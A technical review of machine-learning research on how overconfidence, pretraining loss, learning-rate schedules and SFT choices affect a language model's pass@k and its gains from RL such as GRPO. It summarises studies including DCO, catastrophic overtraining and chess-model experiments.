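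Small errors per token also compound over a response. Suppose a 500-token solution has ten points where the less common of two routes appears 30% of the time in the data, but the model gives it only a 20% probability. A solution that needs the less common route at all ten points is then 58 times less likely under the model than in the data. The KL divergence is 0.028 at each of these points, which raises held-out loss by an average of only 0.0006 per token over the response, too little to notice on a loss curve. An improvement of 0.001 on each of the other 490 tokens would more than cancel this increase.

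### Finetuning that makes right answers harder to find

Chen, Raventós and colleagues studied overconfidence by finetuning Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and testing it on another 500. The model learned to give the answer without writing out any reasoning. The table shows its test results after each epoch (one pass over the training data).

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
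|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Every extra epoch raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256. The larger Llama-3-70B behaved similarly, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

These results don't include held-out cross-entropy, but it probably rose. A right answer with a probability below 1 in 4,000 adds more than 8 nats to the loss on its problem, and many more problems had right answers this unlikely after the fourth epoch. If held-out loss did rise, it would have revealed the overfitting, and these results are weak evidence that low *held-out* loss can be harmful.

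The 8B model's pass@4k on AIME24, a harder competition, fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would score about 98% with 4,000 tries. The drop therefore shows that the model's guesses became less varied, but it is weak evidence that the model lost any ability to solve the problems.

To test whether overconfidence was responsible, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to its greedy answer, which it produces by choosing the most likely token at each step. This probability rose over training, and by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were right. Drawing more samples from such a model mostly repeats the same mistakes.

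The researchers also prove that the best level of confidence falls as the number of samples grows. Suppose the answer that a model ranks $i$-th is right with probability $p_i$, and the model gives it probability $q_i$. Then

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - \sum_i p_i (1-q_i)^N .$$

Suppose a model samples from two candidate answers, the first right 70% of the time and the second 30%. To maximize the chance that at least one sample is right, the probability $q_1$ of sampling the first answer should be 1 for one sample, 0.7 (the calibrated value) for two, and 0.52 for ten. So with many samples, even a perfectly calibrated model is too confident for this goal.

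A further test points to easy data as a cause. MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. At two points in the first epoch, the researchers calculated whether a small update on training problems from each level would lower the pass@256 test loss, which is the negative log of the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. Early in the epoch, problems from every level helped. Near the end, level 2 problems no longer helped and level 1 problems raised the test loss. The model hadn't seen these problems before, so repeated passes can't explain the result. However, the calculation only predicts the effect of one very small update, and doesn't measure the effect of removing easy problems from training.

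### Direct Coverage Optimization

Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose a training loss that targets repeated sampling directly. Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO) replaces $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded answer, with the negative log of the chance that this answer appears at least once in $N$ samples:

$$\ell_{\text{DCO}} = -\log\left(1-(1-p)^N\right).$$

Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

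$$F(N,p) = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}.$$

At $N=1$ the factor is 1 and DCO is the same as cross-entropy. At $N=256$ it is 0.88 when $p = 0.001$, 0.58 when $p = 1/256$, and 0.03 when $p=0.02$. An example therefore stops affecting training soon after its probability passes $1/N$, and training moves on to answers the model still rarely produces. In the main experiment, the researchers replaced any example with a factor below 0.3 to keep batches full.

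On MATH, DCO made the model much less confident and improved pass@N at large $N$. The best results for a given number of test samples came from training with a similar value of $N$, and models trained for large $N$ did worse with few samples.

The gains were smaller in theorem proving, where the model must choose a valid step at each stage of a proof. With about 4,000 attempts, the model trained with cross-entropy proved 37.4% of the theorems in the MiniF2F benchmark. Applying DCO to whole proofs raised this to 38.7%, and the best version that limits confidence at each step reached 39.5%. Five models trained with different confidence limits together proved 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the cross-entropy model with the same total number of samples. Part of that advantage may come from combining five models rather than from DCO itself.

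The results for written reasoning matter more for RL, because language models usually write out their reasoning during RL. When Llama-3-8B was trained on worked solutions, cross-entropy did far less damage. Pass@64 was 51.2% after one epoch, 61.7% after three and 60.9% after five. An approximate version of DCO reached 64.3% after five epochs, but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. It also needs many sampled solutions during training to estimate $p$, which takes roughly ten times the computation of the training step itself.

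All of these experiments used supervised finetuning followed by repeated sampling, with no RL.

### How overconfidence reduces the signal in GRPO

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. Suppose a group has $g$ independent samples, each right with probability $p$. All are right with probability $p^g$, and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^g$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

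$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^g - (1-p)^g .$$

For the rare prompts in the two-model example, a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones 56% of the time for model A ($p=0.05$) and 0.8% of the time for model B ($p=0.0005$). On average, B needs about 125 groups on a rare prompt to get one it can learn from, while A needs fewer than two. If training visits each prompt 20 times and $p$ doesn't otherwise change, B finds a right answer at least once on about 15% of the rare prompts, and A on nearly all of them.

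GRPO partly compensates by weighting rare successes heavily. A single success among 16 samples has an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. But this doesn't make up for a 70-fold difference in the number of mixed groups.

Group size also matters. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates that with $p=0.05$ and groups of eight, 66% of groups give no signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that the formula for this share predicted it almost perfectly at each step of a GRPO run on 6,000 simulated prompts ($R^2=0.999$).

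RL can never reinforce an answer with a probability of exactly zero, because that answer never appears in any group. Its gradient is also zero, since the change in an answer's score is proportional to its current probability. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) points out that a softmax with finite scores never gives a probability of exactly zero, but an answer can still be too unlikely to turn up in any realistic number of samples. A small probability also slows learning. With one right and one wrong answer and exact policy gradients, raising the right answer's probability from 0.0005 to 0.5 takes about 80 times as many small steps as raising it from 0.05 to 0.5.

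RL can make progress on prompts where every sample fails. Progress on related prompts can raise $p$, because all prompts share the model's parameters. Changing the advantage can also help. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every right response an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, so a group of failures still lowers the probability of its wrong answers. But that probability can move to other wrong answers as well as to the right one, and the average push towards the right answer is still weak when $p$ is tiny.

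Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on problems where all eight samples had failed. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.) This training raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, so all-fail groups can be useful, although standard GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

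### Can Best-of-N stand in for RL?

The formula gives one reason to expect that it can. The chance of a mixed group is pass@$g$ minus $p^g$, which nearly equals pass@$g$ for difficult prompts. It is harder to say whether pass@k before RL also predicts the result of a whole RL run.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It used pass@k because a Best-of-N selector can miss a right answer. The RL models did better with one sample, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead of its RL version at $k=128$. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern for models with 1.5 and 3 billion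 parameters.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On AIME24, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL model solved. The starting model also gave high probability to the RL model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems.

If they are right, pass@k at large $k$ is roughly an upper limit on what RL can reach, but a loose one. Across the six RL algorithms they compared, pass@1 after RL was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256, so two models with the same pass@256 could end up with very different scores after RL.

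Several replies dispute the conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. When they used another language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, RL improved a 32-billion-parameter model's results at every $k$ up to 1,024. But lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing. They also read the starting model's solutions to 25 mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of them.

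Other replies look for problems that become solvable only after RL. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found some that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, although more problems became unsolvable. (A problem with a 1% success rate has an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of these may have been within reach from the start.) Wu and colleagues used about 1,000 to 16,000 samples per question. One of the RL-trained models they tested solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that takes images as well as text solved no two-turn mazes even with 512 samples, but solved about 10% of them after RL. RL can therefore make some problems solvable that repeated sampling from the starting model doesn't solve, though in the larger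 comparisons it made more problems unsolvable.

Aphale and Liu (2026) test the proxy more directly in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They ran GRPO from programming checkpoints that had nearly the same pass@64 before RL, between 0.90 and 0.93. The checkpoints' best pass@10 during RL ranged from 0.48 to 0.81, although the gap was much smaller in a larger evaluation after RL. They also cite an earlier study by Kang and colleagues, in which pass@64 combined with a measure of held-out loss predicted RL results well across models ($R^2=0.94$).

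Best-of-N is therefore a useful check on whether a model can sample right answers before RL. It is less reliable for ranking starting points that all pass, so a training method that improves Best-of-N still needs to be tested with RL.

### Overconfidence before RL and entropy loss during it

RL also makes models more confident, so a model that is overconfident after RL may not have started that way. A right-or-wrong reward does not favor keeping several solutions to a problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. Sampling adds to this effect because the model produces its more probable responses more often, so they get more reinforcement.

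When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was clearly overconfident before this training, but pretraining may not be the cause, since *Know When You're Wrong* notes that Qwen3 models had already been through GRPO.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO made a mathematics model give higher probability to both its right and wrong responses. The paper attributes the loss of policy entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, because RL raises their probability and lowers that of the alternatives. Performance can improve without this loss. When the researchers added a bonus that kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose further than it did without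 the bonus.

Restoring entropy after RL only partly recovers the lost pass@k. Yue and colleagues sampled from an RL model at a higher temperature, which spreads out its probabilities, until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's. Average entropy can also be a misleading measure of diversity. Wu and colleagues found RL models whose token choices had become more varied while their final answers had become less varied.

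To tell the two problems apart, researchers need to measure pass@k before RL and track it during training. Model B's problem is there from the start, because its rare answers are nearly out of reach at the first step of RL. In the experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, much of the drop in pass@256 came during RL. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two benchmarks barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping earlier would have avoided that drop, but it would not help model B.

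## Do language models with lower pretraining loss finetune better or worse?

Most of the evidence so far comes from finetuning models that someone else had pretrained, or sampling from them repeatedly. Other studies vary the pretraining itself, by training for longer or changing the recipe or model size, and then finetune every version in the same way. The studies that end with RL have mostly found that models with lower pretraining loss do better. The clearest evidence that they do worse comes from SFT, and the most detailed explanation for it is that finetuning damages some models' weights more easily than others', not that the models are overconfident.

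### When longer pretraining gives a worse finetuned model

Springer and colleagues studied OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Before finetuning, later checkpoints scored better on every benchmark, through the end of the run at 3 trillion tokens. The researchers then finetuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a collection of dialogues with an assistant, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

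After this finetuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining brought no overall benefit after finetuning. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining".

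The result depends on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was finetuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its answers but lowered its scores on some text benchmarks. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it had seen far less text for its size. OLMo-1B began to get worse at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger model had reached only about 430. (A common rule for compute-efficient pretraining is about 20.) If this ratio is what matters, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

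In another comparison of checkpoints, extra pretraining made little difference to the quality of the finetuned chat model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also finetuned successive checkpoints on Anthropic-HH. With longer pretraining, loss on unseen dialogues from that dataset fell steadily, while loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or rose slightly. Models finetuned from somewhat earlier checkpoints won nearly half of their direct comparisons with the finetuned final checkpoint.

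*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a larger gap between two checkpoints of one run, taken at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. After further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, which was much better than the later checkpoint and also better than the final one. Further pretraining did improve results on mathematics, however. The researchers had also picked the two checkpoints because one did consistently well on a set of small tests and the other consistently badly. The gap therefore suggests that neighbouring checkpoints can differ a lot, but it is only weak evidence that pretraining on more tokens does harm.

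### Why the weights become easier to damage

To find out why OLMo-1B got worse, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much perplexity on web text rose.

The noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, which the researchers call "progressive sensitivity". Before the noise was added, perplexity kept falling as pretraining went on, but afterward it first fell and then rose, because the added damage eventually outweighed the improvement from pretraining. With more noise, perplexity started rising earlier in pretraining.

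Finetuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise. Tuning the learning rate for each model sometimes avoided the problem, because a smaller learning rate changes the weights less. But on two of the classification datasets, results on the finetuning task eventually got worse with longer pretraining, even at the best learning rate. On other datasets, including mathematics and code, those results didn't get worse, but the model lost more of what it had learned from web text.

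A simplified theory shows how this can happen. The network consists of two $d \times d$ matrices multiplied together, and it learns a linear map by minimising squared error. It picks up the map's features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, where $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$-th. Now add noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight. Learning feature $n$ changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

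$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2 .$$

The $\sigma_n^2$ term is the improvement from learning the feature. The other term is the extra damage from noise in each matrix passing through the other matrix's new weights for that feature. The improvement is proportional to $\sigma_n^2$ but the damage is proportional to $\sigma_n$, so learning weak features does more harm than good.

Suppose that $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$ and that the features have strengths 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. If the bound is exact, learning the first two features lowers the noisy network's loss by 3 and 0.5, while learning the other two raises it by 0.04 and 0.06. Without noise, learning any of the four lowers the loss.

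In this theory, finetuning similarly moves each learned feature from its pretraining strength towards the strength that suits the new task, and leaves features that the network hasn't learned at zero. The more features the network learns in pretraining, the more finetuning can distort. Springer and colleagues prove that if the two tasks differ enough and nothing restrains the finetuning, further pretraining eventually increases the pretraining loss measured after finetuning. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays this increase, but also makes the network worse at the new task.

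None of this involves overconfidence, because the network in the theory outputs numbers rather than probabilities, so coverage doesn't apply to it. A language model could have both problems at once, and we can't tell from a drop in benchmark scores after SFT which one caused it.

The theory also depends on the finetuning task being a poor match for pretraining. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) makes different assumptions and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, more pretraining data improves downstream performance along a power law and makes SFT less sensitive to wrong labels. Experiments are needed to tell which theory better describes real language models.

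According to Springer and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2022) kept pretraining models after the loss had converged and found that the extra training improved transfer to other tasks. This also seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' findings, but they see no contradiction because pretraining on web-scale text rarely converges. Loss hardly changes after convergence, so Liu and colleagues' models transferred differently despite having nearly the same loss. Both results suggest that finetuning depends on some property of the weights that the loss doesn't measure.

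One candidate is sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move. Finetuning moves the weights, so it should degrade a model's pretrained abilities more in a sharp region than in a flat one. The best evidence that sharpness matters comes from experiments that change it deliberately. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* compares three ways of steering pretraining towards flatter regions in models with 20 to 150 million parameters, and reports up to 80% less forgetting after finetuning. Applying one of the methods to an existing one-billion-parameter model, as a short extra phase, reduced forgetting after mathematics training by 31%.

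### Recipes that lower the loss and hurt finetuning

Pretraining usually ends with a decay of the learning rate, often to a tenth of its peak or to zero. The smaller steps let the weights settle, which lowers the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining without this decay. They pretrained models with one and eight billion parameters under seven schedules. One kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, and the other six lowered it in various ways. Some experiments added "mid-training", a shorter stage on higher-quality data after the main pretraining. The researchers then ran SFT on every model, searching for the best SFT learning rate each time.

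The table compares the model with a constant learning rate with the best of the decayed models. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Setting | Difference in held-out loss | Difference in score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
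| 1B, 2 trillion tokens with mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 |

In all six settings, the model with the constant learning rate had higher held-out loss and did slightly better after SFT. The eight-billion-parameter model with mid-training allows a cleaner comparison, because two versions share the same pretraining and differ only in whether the learning rate decayed during mid-training. The version with decay had the lowest loss of all and scored 2.5 points lower after SFT.

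Yano and colleagues attribute the result to sharpness, which was two to three times higher in the models trained with learning rate decay. Across the seven one-billion-parameter models, sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after SFT. This is suggestive, but only one of the seven kept its learning rate constant, so that model strongly influences the correlation.

Among their six eight-billion-parameter models with a decaying learning rate, however, those with lower loss nearly always scored higher after SFT (the rank correlation between loss and score is about −0.9). Loss predicted the score well when the models had similar schedules, but not when the comparison included the model with no decay, whose loss was high for a different reason.

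The same thing could explain some of the poor predictions in the study by Zeng and colleagues, where perplexity did worse than chance at predicting which of two pretrained variants would finetune better. Fifty variants make 1,225 pairs. Suppose ten of them were pretrained with an objective that gives them higher left-to-right perplexity than the other forty but makes them finetune better. Choosing the variant with lower perplexity would then be wrong for all 400 pairs that match one of the ten with one of the forty. Even if it were right for 60% of the remaining 825 pairs, it would be right for only 40% overall. These numbers are invented, but they show that a single change to the recipe that affects loss and finetuning in opposite directions can produce a result worse than chance, even if lower loss isn't harmful in itself.

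A small change to the pretraining data can also greatly affect RL. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) started six branches from one partly pretrained checkpoint and gave each branch different data for its last 500 million tokens, at most 1% of what the model had already seen. After the same SFT, all six scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability. But they differed widely after further training with identical RL, or with direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers).

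That experiment showed that models can look the same just before RL and still respond to it differently, which makes it harder to rank them by any single number measured beforehand. It did not test whether loss predicts the result of RL.

### Can another measurement do better than loss?

Pretraining loss may not capture how a model will respond to changes in its weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) measures this response directly by making many copies of a pretrained model, each with small random changes to its weights, and recording what share of the copies do better on a task than the original. This share is the density of good solutions around the pretrained weights. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models had a higher density. In current models, the density was high enough that trying random changes and keeping the best was an effective way to improve them.

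This is compatible with progressive sensitivity, the finding that random changes to the weights harmed Springer and colleagues' models more as pretraining went on. Springer and colleagues measured average damage to the loss on web text, while *Neural Thickets* counts the changes that help with a particular task. A typical change can do more damage even as a larger share of changes help with some task. The changes that helped with one task in *Neural Thickets* often made the model worse at others.

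The density may not be a property of the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output scores, which makes some tokens more likely and others less. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. Their explanation is that a small change to the weights acts mainly by shifting the output scores, so trying many changes produces a variety of answers to select from or vote on. If they are right, the density measures something close to what Best-of-N measures, which is whether good answers turn up when the outputs vary.

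To be useful for choosing between starting points, the density would have to work where loss fails, for example between two checkpoints of the same size. The trend across the Qwen2.5 models doesn't test this, because larger models generally have lower loss too, and loss would rank them in much the same order.

A more direct approach is to finetune each checkpoint a little and see how quickly it improves. *No Second Run* (2026) does this with SFT. For most models, the score rises roughly linearly with the log of the amount of finetuning data, and the paper calls the slope the model's "learning aptitude". The results show that a checkpoint's score before finetuning doesn't fully capture how much it would gain from further training.

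*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tries the same idea using RL with random rewards. These rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so any improvement must come from tendencies the checkpoint already has. On grade-school math problems, none of the 200 runs from OLMo-2 checkpoints before mid-training ended with accuracy of 50% or more, compared with 15 of the 96 runs from mid-training checkpoints. In one comparison, two checkpoints had the same accuracy before RL, but the later one was a more useful starting point. However, all 15 successful runs fell below 50% under a stricter rule for reading answers, so part of the difference comes from how the models formatted their answers.

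### Chess models whose loss predicts their results after RL

Shen and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence that lower pretraining loss helps finetuning. They chose chess because a program can check every move and because a small model can learn to play reasonably well, which makes it practical to repeat the whole training process many times.

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human games from Lichess, an online chess site. Each model then went through the same SFT, which taught it to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, followed by GRPO on chess puzzles. For four of the sizes, between 20 and 680 million parameters, the researchers ran RL from checkpoints with 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining.

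The rank correlation between held-out pretraining loss and pass@1 after RL was −0.93 with the smallest amount of RL compute and −0.99 with the largest. The score before RL was less strongly correlated with pretraining loss.

One likely reason for this strengthening is that models with more pretraining also gain more from each tenfold increase in RL. That gain had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A model with more pretraining therefore tends to start RL ahead and then pull further away. (The scores behind these correlations come from lines fitted to each run, so those for the largest amounts of RL may depend on extending the lines of some shorter runs.)

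A developer with a fixed compute budget still has to decide when to stop pretraining and start RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share to use for RL rose from 5% of a small budget to 32% of a large one. When the budget was small, the extra RL gained by starting early couldn't make up for the weaker starting point. The best share was higher for large budgets because further pretraining brought smaller and smaller gains.

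These findings are about pass@1, which would not show a loss of coverage like model B's in the earlier two-model example. But before RL, pass@16 kept improving with more pretraining at every model size, so lower loss did not reduce coverage, at least up to 16 samples. After SFT, pretraining loss still predicted pass@k for larger $k$, but less well than it predicted pass@1.

RL did little to improve pass@16. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, so spending the same amount of computation on more pretraining often raised it more than RL did.

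To find the cause, the researchers tracked the probability of each legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened right moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a right move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves on many hard puzzles where the right move stayed outside the top three. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

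Chess is a narrow test because the models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, each puzzle has a single accepted solution, and the reward is unambiguous. To see whether the pattern holds for text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical. They took 14 checkpoints from this run and applied a short learning-rate decay to each so that their losses could be compared fairly. After SFT and RL on mathematics problems, checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher, and those with more pretraining again improved faster.

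This smaller experiment is in some ways more relevant to the anti-correlation claim than the chess results, because it holds model size fixed, compares checkpoints from one run, removes the difference in learning rate and ends with RL. It showed no sign of a reversal. But it covers one model, reports only pass@1 and stops at 200 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the amount at which OLMo-1B began to finetune worse.

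### RL from early checkpoints

Bansal and colleagues asked how little pretraining a model needs before RL works. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code, and ran RL from intermediate checkpoints without SFT first.

After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL. (These comparisons gave SFT one worked solution per problem. With about 23 solutions per problem, SFT followed by RL had the highest pass@1, and SFT alone had the highest pass@32.)

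So a model doesn't need low loss for RL to start working, but that doesn't mean higher loss is better. Early checkpoints were also less reliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL made no progress with some random seeds, and the main results include only the runs that made progress. The paper compares its RL results with the number of pretraining tokens and with pass@k before RL, but not with loss.

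Running RL directly on a pretrained checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT came first, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, as in the studies that found RL narrowing what a model can solve. This suggests that SFT, not pretraining, is the stage that makes RL narrow the model's answers. However, Yue and colleagues found that starting models sometimes overtook their RL versions only after tens or hundreds of samples, so the pretrained checkpoint might still overtake its RL version beyond 32 samples.

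Pretraining data mattered more than model size. On the harder MATH problems, RL modestly improved the original one-billion-parameter checkpoints. Quadrupling the model's size didn't increase the gain, but adding 10 billion math-rich tokens to the smaller model's pretraining increased it substantially. A loss averaged over all kinds of text would predict this difference poorly, because it also falls when a larger model gets better at text unrelated to mathematics.

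### How the results fit together

The studies' results conflict less when grouped by what each study varied and how it finished training. The table leaves out studies that changed only the SFT stage, such as the one by Aphale and Liu, because they don't test the effect of pretraining loss.

| Study | Models compared | Last stage | Did lower pretraining loss go with better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
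| Springer and colleagues, OLMo-1B | Checkpoints | SFT | No, beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens |
| Zeng and colleagues | Recipes at one size | SFT | No |
| Yano and colleagues | Learning-rate schedules at one size | SFT | No for decay against no decay; mostly yes among the decayed 8B models |
| Shen and colleagues, chess | Sizes and checkpoints | RL | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues, mathematics | Checkpoints | RL | Yes |
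| Bansal and colleagues | Checkpoints, sizes and data | RL | Not measured; higher pass@k before RL went with better results |

The negative results all come from SFT at a fixed model size, while the positive results come from RL, and the strongest of those pools models of different sizes. Pooling can hide a reversal, as in the earlier example with a small and a large model. In the invented numbers below, the reversal barely changes the pooled correlation. Each cell gives a checkpoint's pretraining loss and then its score after RL.

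| Model size | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.20, 18 | 3.05, 24 | 3.00, 21 |
| Medium | 2.80, 33 | 2.65, 40 | 2.60, 37 |
| Large | 2.45, 49 | 2.30, 57 | 2.25, 54 |

Across all nine checkpoints, the rank correlation between loss and score is −0.95. The checkpoint with lower loss scores higher in 33 of the 36 possible pairs. In the other three, which compare middle and late checkpoints of the same size, the checkpoint with lower loss scores three points lower.

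Even a correlation of −0.99 allows mistakes of this kind. With 36 models in perfect order, swapping the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on would only weaken the correlation from −1 to −0.995. The chess results are therefore strong evidence that large differences in loss matter for RL, but much weaker evidence about small differences late in a run.

A finetuned model's score depends on how good the pretrained model was and how much of that quality survives finetuning. A large model is usually enough better than a small one that it still scores higher after finetuning. But pretraining improves a model only slightly between two late checkpoints, so a modest increase in sensitivity to finetuning can outweigh the improvement. Learning-rate decay can have a similar effect because it lowers the loss while increasing sharpness.

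Two explanations remain for why the RL studies haven't found a reversal within one size. The models may have been pretrained on too few tokens. Shen and colleagues' mathematics model reached 200 tokens per parameter and Bansal and colleagues' smaller model reached 50 to 60, while OLMo-1B finetuned normally until about 2,500. Alternatively, RL may do less damage than SFT. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. If that holds more widely, extra sensitivity would matter less when RL is applied directly to a pretrained model. It could still matter in the usual sequence, where SFT comes first and may damage the model before RL starts.

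An experiment could separate the two explanations by running RL on checkpoints of a small model from before and after its SFT results begin to fall, both with and without SFT first. Each checkpoint would need the same learning-rate decay, and researchers would need to report held-out loss, pass@1 and pass@k. The published OLMo-1B checkpoints cover the right range of tokens, but Springer and colleagues tested them only with SFT.

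## Does a better supervised checkpoint give worse results after RL?

Several groups have run RL from different SFT checkpoints of the same pretrained model. Checkpoints that score higher after SFT usually score higher after RL too. Most exceptions come from long SFT on a small dataset, which can keep raising the pre-RL score while making RL less effective.

These experiments vary SFT, not pretraining, so they can't show that a lower pretraining loss is harmful. Some of the harm comes from repeating small datasets, which large-scale pretraining rarely does. Findings about how RL affects an overconfident policy are more likely to apply to pretraining, because RL starts from the model's current probabilities whichever stage produced them. Checks made just before RL, such as pass@k, can also apply.

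### How well SFT scores predict results after RL

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models, starting from Llama3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Qwen3-4B. They trained each model on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then with GRPO, and compared pass@1 before and after RL, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

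Repeating data was one way to get a misleadingly high score after SFT. Training on the same examples for eight epochs instead of two gave a higher score after SFT but a visibly lower one after RL. With Llama3-8B, SFT on more varied, unrepeated data scored 5% lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than SFT on repeated data, but 5.9% higher after RL. A little repetition did help in most of the experiments, where two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

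Models trained on the shortest solutions also improved faster during supervised training than models trained on randomly chosen solutions, but were well behind after RL. The shortest solutions are close to what the model would write anyway, so it learns them quickly.

Qwen3-4B is the most extreme case. SFT greatly improved its score, but after RL, most of the SFT versions scored about the same as or lower than the model trained with RL alone. Two scored higher, one trained on the longest solutions and the other on a mixture of the longest and shortest.

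Despite these exceptions, pass@1 after SFT had a clear positive correlation with the result after RL. The table compares its rank correlation with those of two other predictors.

| Models compared | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, varying amount and repetition of data | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, varying amount and repetition of data | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
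| Llama3-8B, varying choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, varying choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

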